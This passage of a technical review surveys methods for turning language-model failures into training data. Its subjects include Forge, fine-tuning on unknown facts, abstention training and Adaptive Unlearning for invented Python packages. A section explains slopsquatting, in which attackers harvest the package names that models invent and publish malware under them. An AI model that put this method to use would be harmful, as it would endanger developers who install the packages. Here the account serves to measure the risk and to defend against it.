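If it also expands its own questions, every round multiplies the whole set by 1 + p, and the total becomes

n(1 + p)ʲ.

With 1,000 seeds and an error rate of 30%, both versions add 300 questions in the first round. In the second round, the seed-only version adds another 300, while the other adds 390, which is 30% of the 1,300 questions it now has. After ten rounds, the seed-only version has at most 4,000 questions and the other has about 13,800.

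The measured growth fits these formulas well. Starting from 100 GSM8K seeds, ten rounds produced 471 new problems under the seed-only rule and 4,302 without it, and both totals correspond to an error rate just under one half. The model trained on the larger set was less accurate (18.32% against 23.75%). On CaseHOLD, a test of legal reasoning, the difference was small (63.75% against 64.50%). Lee and colleagues suggest that the larger set did worse because its questions drifted away from the original kind, but the comparison cannot separate this effect from that of inherited errors.

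In the main GSM8K experiments, training on 74 seed problems alone gave 0.99% accuracy, and adding 391 generated problems raised this to 19.56%. With the full training set of 7,473 problems, adding 14,925 problems generated by the teacher raised accuracy from 36.01% to 41.24%. The first gain is larger partly because the model had learned almost nothing from the 74 seed problems, so nearly any sound additions would have helped.

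### Forge: describing the weakness first

A teacher model that sees a single failed question tends to write new ones with the same structure and different names. Yuan and Qian's Forge tries to avoid this by first identifying the type of mistake. Forge mainly optimises prompts, but its method of writing data would work equally well in a fine-tuning loop.

Whenever the program fails, a language model reads the task, the record of what the program did and the feedback. It files the failure under an existing *failure mode*, opens a new mode, or rewrites the description of an old one to cover the new case. In one run, the program had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it had read only the first page of results. Later it had to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, and it accepted only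 two of ten for the same reason. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search". A description this general can be used to generate new tasks in applications where the program has not yet failed.

When prompt search stalls, Forge writes new data for the failure modes it has recorded since it last did so. Modes with more failures get more of the budget. Each attempt includes one of the actual failures, so the generator has a concrete case to work from. The attempts rotate through four kinds of mutation.

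Yuan and Qian illustrate these with a question from HotPotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The question was which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. The program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key listed "Michael Andrew Fox". Forge recorded the mode as a non-canonical form of the answer and wrote four new questions.

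| Mutation | Purpose | New question asks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Apply the same correction elsewhere | The full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II |
| Negative | Show a similar case where the correction is wrong | The professional name of an Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg |
| Boundary | Change the one condition that decides the answer | The professional name of the actor in the original question | Michael J. Fox |
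| Stress | Keep the correction but add distractions | The full name of the musician who wrote "Manic Monday", with articles about other people named Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson |

Without the negative and boundary questions, a model could learn to give everybody's full legal name. AdaTest found this kind of overcorrection in a sentiment classifier only by retesting it. Forge uses these questions to try to prevent overcorrection in the same round as the correction.

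The example also shows how much depends on the checker. The original question asks only which actor it was, and most people would accept "Michael J. Fox". The new questions specify the form of the name, so they teach the model to follow an explicit request. That skill is useful but would not help much with the original question, which contains no such request.

#### Checking the generated items

A verifier separately checks whether each new item is valid and faithful. An item is *valid* if it has the required format and a correct answer, and *faithful* if it exercises the intended failure mode in the intended direction. An easy question with a correct answer is valid but may be unrelated to the weakness. Only items that pass both checks enter the training data.

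The verifier accepted between 73% and 98% of the proposals on the four benchmarks for which Yuan and Qian give counts: 22 of 30 for competition mathematics, 39 of 40 for tasks in simulated apps, 80 of 100 for HotPotQA, and 93 of 100 for labelling financial figures. Of the 36 proposals it did not accept, 11 had malformed output, 9 were only invalid, 7 were only unfaithful, and 9 were both invalid and unfaithful.

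High admission rates do not show that the items are correct, because the same model, GPT-5.5, wrote and verified them. The same error could produce a wrong answer and lead the model to approve it. The verifier can look up evidence, which helps with facts. Yuan and Qian checked a random tenth of the items by hand, but only for duplicates of test questions. SECA's checker, also a language model, accepted many rewrites that people rejected.

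#### What each part contributes

Yuan and Qian added Forge's components one at a time and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks. They used the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its weights frozen.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original program | 55.66 |
| With prompt search | 64.17 |
| With random synthesis added | 62.38 |
| With failure memory added | 68.24 |
| With mutation guidance added | 72.18 |

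Random synthesis, which writes new items from randomly chosen training examples, made the result slightly worse. More data alone therefore does not explain the later gains, at least for prompt search. However, the gain attributed to each addition depends on the order in which they were added, and the table has no result for the four mutations without the failure memory.

A smaller experiment tested the data by using it to update a model's weights with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, eight in this experiment, and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. One copy of the model trained on the original questions and another on the same questions plus Forge's, both for 100 steps.

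| Task | Original questions | Forge questions added | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 100 | 80 | 57 | 65 |
| FiNER-139 (financial labels) | 200 | 93 | 69 | 73 |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 200 | 88 | 43 | 51 |

All three results favour the added data, but each test set has only 100 questions, so the gains are four to eight more correct answers in a single pair of runs. Because both models trained for the same length, the first saw each HotPotQA question eight times on average and the second between four and five times, and less repetition alone might have helped. A third copy trained on 80 additional ordinary questions would have tested this. Yuan and Qian leave it to future work to separate the effect of dataset size from the choice of examples. Forge's questions stayed fixed during the weight training, so the experiment tests the data and not a loop that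 adapts to changing weights.

### Choosing the answer

In mathematics, choosing the training example is usually easy. A model that gets a word problem wrong can benefit from a correct worked solution, because the solution uses arithmetic that the model can mostly already do. The choice is harder when the model lacks a fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) reports a language model's answers to the question "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer was Hubbard County. The model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County. A training example made from this failure could teach the model to answer "Hubbard County", teach it to answer "I don't know", or lower the probability of "Louisiana".

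#### Teaching the missing fact

Supplying the right answer seems the natural choice, but it can make the model worse at other questions. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They first sorted questions by how reliably the model could answer them. The model saw each question after ten different sets of worked examples, and each time the researchers recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave four groups:

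- **Well known** (24% of the questions): the most probable answer was always correct.
- **Half known** (23%): the most probable answer was correct for some sets of examples and wrong for others.
- **Barely known** (17%): the most probable answer was never correct, but a random sample sometimes was.
- **Unknown** (36%): no answer was ever correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on test questions fell as it learned them. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

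accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until the model has learned the unknown facts too, the formula's result drops to about 36.4%.

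Training on unknown facts alone did the most damage. After the model had memorised them, it answered only 55.8% of the well-known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after training on well-known facts. Unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on a development set peaked, but this was mainly because the model had learned few of them by then, which left most of the failures uncorrected.

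This complicates a failure-driven loop, because selecting failures raises the share of unknown facts. If such a loop started from these questions and kept only those where the model's most probable answer was wrong, it would discard the well-known ones and some of the half-known ones. The unknown share would rise from 36% to between 47% and 68%, depending on how many half-known questions the model got wrong.

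#### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know, such as which country a place is in. They tested it on other well-known facts that were not in the training data, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered that question correctly before fine-tuning.

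Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training data left out the unknown facts. Half of the mixed dataset was facts the model already knew, so including known facts did not prevent the loss. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) likewise reports that replaying old facts during fine-tuning only partly prevents a model from losing them.

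The remedy that worked best was *self-distillation*, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on the known facts for one pass and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(p_frozen ‖ p).

L_task is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the training answer. The second term compares the probabilities that the frozen copy and the current model assign to every possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they diverge, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full formula also rescales both sets of probabilities. The model can still learn that a place is in Greece, but any other change in its predictions increases the loss.

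| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to about 2 and only slightly reduced new learning. Updating only the attention layers, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it suits a developer who wants to change the format or style of answers. Self-distillation also worked on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which kept about 95% of the held-out facts, compared with 85% to 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

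Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting: the model might run out of storage, learn a general habit of answering whether or not it knows, or confuse new facts with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had plausible names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes like Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million places with plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on places with random codes lowered it by at most 4 points at any scale.

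A storage limit or a general habit of answering should have caused similar damage in both cases. Interference explains the difference. The model's internal representation of Bergadena is close to those of real cities, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for Milan. A test with 10,000 new places supports this, as accuracy on real places fell more when the new names were more plausible. It fell by 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for names with some random parts, and 10.3 points for fully plausible names.

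Accuracy fell most on facts that the model half knew. On the two larger models, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on these facts by 18 to 19 points, compared with 11 to 12 points for well-known facts. Self-distillation prevented about 90% of this loss. In an adaptive loop, these losses would appear as new failures in the next round. If the loop repaired them by teaching more unfamiliar facts, it could keep causing new failures.

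The problem also appeared with ordinary training data. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points with self-distillation, while the two methods produced replies of about the same quality. The effect was smaller than in the fact-only experiment, but a dataset made entirely of knowledge failures would be closer to that experiment.

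#### Sorting failures before training

These results suggest that a loop should determine why the model failed before attaching an answer. Half-known facts are good candidates for training on correct answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, even with early stopping, fine-tuning on half-known facts gave 43.6% overall accuracy, the best of any single group, compared with 40.5% for well-known facts and 37.5% for unknown ones. Half-known facts resemble Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, so the ten-paraphrase test could help identify them.

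When a model fails because it doesn't know a fact, the developer has to decide whether the model needs to store that fact in its weights. If so, self-distillation limits the damage caused by training on it. If not, the developer can train the model to look the fact up or to say that it does not know.

### Admitting ignorance

*R-Tuning*, by Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), is the best-known method for training a model to indicate when it lacks knowledge. The researchers ran the model once over the training questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned the model on every question and its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. ReverseGen's calibration experiment used a similar label.

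On questions from MMLU, this raised LLaMA-13B's average precision (a measure of whether confident answers tend to be right) from 51.93 with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.87. A three-billion-parameter model gained less than one point, and on one set of unfamiliar topics LLaMA-7B did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The later work on new facts also points to a drawback of the format, which keeps the correct answer in every example and so still trains the model on facts that are new to it. Replacing the answer with "I don't know" avoids this.

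Gekhman and colleagues tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where the model knew half the answers. The trained model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. When trained on the true answers instead, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Longer training lowered that figure to 38.8%, while the model trained with "I don't know" stayed at 61.8% on the questions it answered. Across all questions, the replacement cut false answers from 57% to about 22%, but it also cut correct answers from 43% to about 36%, so the model refused some questions it could have answered.

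*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) varied only the labels on unfamiliar training questions and likewise found that they influence how a model answers other questions it doesn't know. Models trained with true answers to those questions increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions, while models trained to answer "I don't know" increasingly said that instead. Both still answered most familiar questions correctly.

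#### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without fixed labels. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a correct answer a reward of +1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a false answer −1. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

on average. This is above zero only when q exceeds one half, so the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. If an admission of ignorance also earned −1, guessing would always pay unless q were zero.

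Wei and colleagues compared several methods on four sets of factual questions. For R-Tuning, they counted a question as unknown if none of 256 sampled answers was correct, and replaced its answer with "I don't know". The table gives the average shares of false and correct answers given without access to documents. Abstentions make up the rest.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: false | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: false | Llama-3.1-8B: correct |
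|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 61.4% | 22.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 78.7% | 21.3% | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| R-Tuning | 11.3% | 9.8% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Reward of −1 for abstaining | 70.6% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| TruthRL | 12.9% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 31.0% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers increased false answers on both models, mostly because the models stopped abstaining. R-Tuning made Qwen abstain on nearly four fifths of the questions and cut its correct answers by more than half. With TruthRL, Qwen gave a similar share of false answers as with R-Tuning, but almost twice as many correct ones.

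Comparisons like this are confounded because a model can give fewer false answers just by answering fewer questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods at equal answer rates. Their alternative trains the model only to answer correctly, then uses a separate confidence score to withhold answers that fall below a cut-off the developer can adjust. The best-performing confidence score came from a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right.

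Averaged across three question sets and three models of seven to eight billion parameters, this combination's error rate was 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage over TruthRL came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models.

The same study found that TruthRL's answer rate is hard to control. By the arithmetic above, raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 75%, and lowering the reward to −0.5 should reduce the threshold to 25%. But in eight of nine cases, the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points across these settings.

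Labels such as "I don't know" also go out of date, because they describe what one version of the model could answer. The next round of training may teach the model the missing fact or make it forget another. An adaptive loop would therefore have to retest the questions before reusing the labels. A probe needs refitting for the same reason, although it doesn't change the training answers.

#### Ignorance and denial

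Abstentions need careful wording. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to the video game Minecraft after the models were trained. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides, and the correct answer is four. Gemma 4 31B replied that the supplied documents did not contain the answer and listed only other kinds of horse armour. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide no points.

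The second reply is false, though it may look cautious. A careless checker could accept it as an abstention, and a teacher could write many like it into a training set. The model would then learn to deny the existence of anything unfamiliar. A denial belongs in the training data only if the checker can establish that the thing does not exist, for example by looking up a software package in a registry.

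### Suppressing the false answer

Training can also lower the probability of the specific falsehood that the model produced. Preference methods such as DPO do this with pairs of answers in which the false one is rejected. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), several groups have used DPO to make models more likely to express uncertainty than to give a wrong answer on unknown questions. These pairs train the model to abstain and also make the false answer less likely. A loop needs no extra step to get the rejected answer, because the target model has just written it.

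Suppressing a wrong answer is unreliable when the model has no better answer to give. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so whatever probability "Louisiana" loses must go to other answers, perhaps "New Mexico". For example, when Wei and colleagues gave −1 to "I don't know" as well as to every false answer, both models gave false answers more often than under plain prompting.

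A falsehood is often hard to isolate. If a long answer contains one wrong date, lowering the probability of the whole text penalises the true sentences too. Invented software packages are easier to handle because the error is usually a single name that a program can locate exactly, and the surrounding code may be good. A real library often does the same job, so training can shift probability from the invented name to the real one, for example from quickplot to matplotlib.

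## How does a complete adaptive loop work? The case of invented software packages

Adaptive Unlearning is a method for training coding models not to invent software packages. It repeatedly looks for prompts on which the model invents a package, trains the model to name real packages instead, and rewords the prompts that no longer cause errors. Spracklen and colleagues introduced it in *LLM Ghostbusters*, the source of the quickplot example. They tested it on two open models, with separate tests of the loss, reuse of cached samples and rewording of prompts.

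### Why invented package names matter

A Python programmer usually installs a library with the command "pip install" followed by its name. The command fetches whatever the public registry, PyPI (the Python Package Index), holds under that name. JavaScript's equivalent registry is npm. Anyone with an email address can publish a new package on either without review. An attacker therefore only has to ask a model many coding questions and publish malware under the package names it invents.

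The attack works only if the model invents the same names again. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, report that about 45% of invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt, and about 60% came back at least once in ten repeats. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented such attacks in 2023. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the attacks got the name *slopsquatting* in April 2025, at Seth Larson's suggestion.

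Invented names can also spread without an attacker. The security company Aikido describes react-codeshift, a JavaScript package name that a model probably made up while writing instructions for coding agents. Copies of the instructions had reached 237 code repositories by the time a researcher noticed the name and registered it before anyone else could. The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

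Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) published the first large measurement of how often models invent packages in *We Have a Package for You!*, which had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November.

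| Model | Named packages that did not exist | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of prompts, and an answer without code names no packages. The lowest rate in the first column is about the same as the lowest from 2024 (3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo), but DeepSeek, whose weights are open, no longer does worse than the commercial models. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package with such a name could reach users of several companies' products. The study did not cover coding agents that can look packages up.

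Package names also suit research on training loops because looking up a name in a registry is quick and the supply of coding tasks that require packages is unlimited.

### The two methods behind it

In an early attempt, Spracklen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples without invented packages. The rate of invented packages fell by more than 80%, but the quality of the model's code declined notably. To avoid this loss, Adaptive Unlearning borrows from *machine unlearning*, a family of methods for making a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch.

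#### Partial Model Collapse

A model that trains on its own outputs over and over tends to lose variety, until it produces only a few kinds of output. Researchers call this *model collapse* and usually try to prevent it. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, cause it on purpose, but only for questions whose answers the model should forget. Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), repeats three steps:

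1. Sample n answers to each of these questions from the current model.
2. Give each answer x a reward r(x), and choose one answer at random with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)/τ). The lower the temperature τ, the more strongly the choice favours high rewards.
3. Train the model to make the chosen answer more likely. In the same step, train it on ordinary questions and answers that it should remember.

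In symbols, the next model is the distribution p that maximises

λ · E[log p(x | q)] + E[log p(x̂ | q)].

The first average runs over the ordinary questions q and their answers x. The second runs over the questions to be forgotten, with x̂ as the chosen answer. λ sets how much weight the ordinary questions get.

Suppose that the model gives its old answer 90% of the time and a different answer 10% of the time, and that the rewards are 0 for the old answer and 1 for the different one. With two samples and τ = 1, the different answer is chosen in about 73% of the pairs that contain both answers, and in about 14% of all pairs. A model that learned perfectly from these choices would therefore give the different answer about 14% of the time, and about 20% after another round. Scholten and colleagues prove that, without approximation errors, the rewards converge to their maximum if the original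 model gives some probability to an answer with the maximum reward. PMC can therefore promote only answers that the model already gives occasionally.

In tests on questions about fictitious authors, with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, PMC removed more of the target answers than six other methods did for a similar loss of other knowledge. However, the reward only required an answer to differ from the original, and the models often produced new hallucinations, gibberish, or statements that no information was available.

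This reward would not help with invented packages, because a model could earn it by replacing quickplot with easyplot. PMC also needs a list of the questions in advance, and no such list exists for prompts that make a model invent packages.

#### Negative preference optimisation

An older way to remove an output is *gradient ascent*, which reverses ordinary training to lower the log-probability of the unwanted text. A log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering it long after the model has practically stopped producing the text. The model's other abilities soon deteriorate, and it starts to write gibberish.

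Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a more stable loss. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes the DPO loss, which ReverseGen uses to train its proposer, and drops the preferred item from each pair:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ) ].

Here y is the unwanted output, π(y|x) is its current probability after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. The gradient of this loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight

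W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.67 when the output's probability has halved, and about 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. The training updates therefore shrink as an output becomes rare. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

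NPO also makes a model less likely to use words from the forgotten answers in other texts, which matters for package names. A model trained to forget that John Doe is a carpenter, for example, should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. On Wikipedia passages, Scholten and colleagues found that NPO lowered the probability of tokens from the forgotten answers by 0.12 on average, while PMC changed it in no consistent direction.

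### The loop step by step

Adaptive Unlearning starts from 20 prompts, all requests for Python code. One asks for a wrapper around systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux computers. Another asks for a fast web framework that supports both WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python applications to web servers. Spracklen and colleagues chose prompts for which the untrained model named at least one real and one invented package. Each outer round then runs as follows:

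1. **Sample.** The current model writes five pieces of code for every active prompt, or 100 pieces if all 20 prompts are active.
2. **Check.** A program looks for install commands in the code. It also asks the model which packages the code requires and which would be useful for the task. It then looks up every name in a copy of PyPI's list that the researchers saved before the experiments.
3. **Mark.** The program labels each token as part of a real package name, part of an invented one, or neither.
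4. **Train.** The model trains on the same marked samples many times. In the main runs it made 20 of these inner passes, so 100 samples gave it 2,000 training examples. Training changes all the model's weights, not a small added set.
5. **Retire and reword.** A prompt is exhausted when none of its samples contains an invented package, or when it has been in use for five outer rounds. The model then rewrites it in different words, keeping the technical goal and the packages required. It always works from the original prompt, so that changes do not accumulate, and it can reword each prompt up to six times.

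The next round begins with new samples from the changed model.

The target model thus writes the samples, lists the packages and rewords the prompts. The method needs no teacher and no human labels. Its search is also much simpler than SECA's or HFuzzer's, because it does not select the rewordings that cause the most errors. A reworded prompt joins the active set and leaves it if the model gives a clean set of samples. The only selection is retirement, which removes easy prompts quickly and keeps difficult ones for up to five rounds.

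Rewording is safer here than in SECA's search, where a rewrite that changes a question's meaning makes its stored answer wrong. Adaptive Unlearning stores no answer with the prompt. If a rewording accidentally turns a request for a web framework into one for a web scraper, the registry still shows which of the named packages exist.

The main runs are listed with ten outer rounds. A prompt that kept producing invented packages would use five of those rounds before it was first reworded, so only prompts that the model quickly learned to handle could have gone through all six rewordings.

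### The three-part loss

Suppose that the model lists "matplotlib, quickplot" as the packages its code needs. The tokens of matplotlib belong to a real name and those of quickplot to an invented one. The comma belongs to neither. The loss treats the three sets separately:

L = λ_retain · L_CE(retain) + λ_forget · L_NPO(forget) + λ_reg · L_CE(reg).

For a set of token positions S, L_CE is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token,

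L_CE(S) = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x), summed over the positions t in S,

where yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before it, and x is the prompt. Lowering this loss makes the tokens in S more likely. L_NPO is the negative preference loss, without the constant factor 2/β, and it makes the invented names less likely. The weights λ were 1.00 for real names, 1.25 for invented names and 1.00 for everything else. Spracklen and colleagues picked them from four combinations.

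The first term of the loss, which covers real package names, comes from PMC. The model trains on its own outputs after a selection step, with a registry lookup in place of the reward. This loss can use a partly correct answer, which PMC would have to accept or reject as a whole. For example, it can reinforce the real package matplotlib and suppress the invented quickplot in the same line.

**Invented names.** The second term pushes down the names that the lookup rejects. On its own it could shift probability to other invented names.

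The third term covers all the other tokens, such as ordinary code, prompts and punctuation. When Spracklen and colleagues' first version left these tokens out of the loss, the model's coding ability declined severely and it kept writing without stopping. They describe the added term as an anchor to the original model, but the formula contains no copy of that model. The term reinforces whatever the current model wrote in the latest samples, so after the first round it can anchor the model to habits picked up during training. The self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts is a stricter anchor, because it compares every prediction with a frozen copy of the model.

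Keeping the sets apart prevents training from raising and lowering the same token's probability at once. This works well for package names, but the separation is not complete. A real and an invented name can share a piece such as "plot", so suppressing one may affect the other. An invented package name can also be a word with legitimate uses elsewhere. In the prompt about web frameworks, the model invented packages called wsgi and asgi, but both strings also appear in valid code and in explanations of the two standards. Given what Scholten and colleagues found about NPO, suppressing the package names may make the model less likely to write these words in other contexts. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that such collisions can happen but did not measure them.

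### Results

The target models were DeepSeek-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters. The hallucination rate is the share of packages named by the model that do not exist. The researchers measured it on 40 held-out prompts, which ChatGPT had written as variants of the 20 training prompts. The coding score is the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt, averaged across four standard tests.

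| Method | 7B: invented packages | 7B: coding score | 16B: invented packages | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95 | 13.75% | 77.35 |
| NPO | 14.17% | 66.07 | 17.58% | 76.17 |
| PMC | 11.84% | 51.65 | 16.66% | 67.82 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

Adaptive Unlearning cut the rate by 88% on the smaller model and by 78% on the larger one, more than any other method. The starting rates are several times higher than those Churilov found because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that produce many invented names.

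The smaller model seems to have lost little coding ability as a result. Its average coding score rose slightly, though its score rose from 66.5 to 73.2 on the HumanEval test and fell from 65.1 to 62.2 on MBPP+. The larger model lost 4.2 points on average. Gradient ascent halved that model's hallucination rate and barely lowered its coding scores, so the better choice depends on how much a developer values reducing hallucinations relative to preserving coding ability. Spracklen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the larger model suffered more because it is a *mixture of experts*. It uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the training signal would reach each part of the network less often.

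Gradient ascent did better than NPO on both models and showed no sign of collapse, although NPO was designed to correct gradient ascent's instability. Gradient ascent may have stopped before collapse began, since it ran for only ten passes, while NPO ran for sixty.

The training settings make it hard to say how much of the advantage comes from the method itself. On the smaller model, Adaptive Unlearning used five times the learning rate of the other methods, so each step changed the weights more. Gradient ascent and NPO also trained on only one round of samples. A fairer comparison would give every method its own best learning rate and the same amount of training.

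#### How targeted is the change?

Spracklen and colleagues call the method surgical, meaning that it changes what the model writes about packages and little else. As evidence they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original on three kinds of text. A higher number means a larger change. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Method | Code | Following instructions | Naming packages |
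|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0031 | 0.0679 | 0.1529 |
| NPO | 0.0191 | 0.3565 | 0.7794 |
| PMC | 0.0060 | 0.1820 | 0.3622 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 0.0796 | 0.9905 | 1.4211 |

Adaptive Unlearning changed how the model named packages about 18 times as much as it changed the model's code, and the researchers present this ratio as a sign of precision. By this measure the other methods were more precise, with ratios of about 49 for gradient ascent, 41 for NPO and 60 for PMC. Adaptive Unlearning also changed the model's responses to general instructions about two thirds as much as its answers about packages. The coding tests show that the method did little harm to the smaller model's programming, but they would not detect harm to other uses, such as explaining a concept or writing an email.

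### What each part contributes

#### The loss terms

In one set of experiments, Spracklen and colleagues removed either the suppression of invented names or the reinforcement of real ones.

| Loss | 7B: invented packages | 7B: coding score | 16B: invented packages | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Suppression only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
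| Both | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

On the smaller model, each term alone removed a little under half of the invented packages, and the two together removed most of them. On the larger model, suppression alone removed nearly as many as both terms together, and the main benefit of adding reinforcement was a much better coding score.

The researchers also tracked the probabilities of individual package names during training on the prompt about web frameworks. The invented packages wsgi and asgi started with high probabilities and fell steadily towards zero. Two valid alternatives, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose from almost zero to near certainty. In this example at least, the two terms moved probability from invented names to real ones, as intended.

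The runs differed in more than the loss, however. On the smaller model, the full method had five times the learning rate of the one-sided versions. It also had 20 inner passes, compared with five for the reinforcement-only run and ten for the suppression-only run. Part of its lead may therefore come from heavier training. Results on the larger model give this explanation some support. The suppression-only run on that model had 20 inner passes and a higher learning rate than the full method, and its hallucination rate was within a percentage point of the full method's. The high learning rate might also explain why this run lost so much coding ability.

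#### Inner passes

When the model made only one pass over each batch of cached samples, 13.8% of the packages it named were still invented at the end of training. The rate was lowest with 14 passes, at 4.0%, and was 5.7% with 20. Spracklen and colleagues say a single pass does poorly because the model has no time to learn from one set of samples before another replaces it. With 20 passes, the model's package naming had also moved much further from the original model's, which suggests that it was overfitting the samples.

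They write in their description of the method that the rate fell monotonically from ten passes upwards, but in the ablation it was higher with 20 passes than with 14.

#### Rewordings

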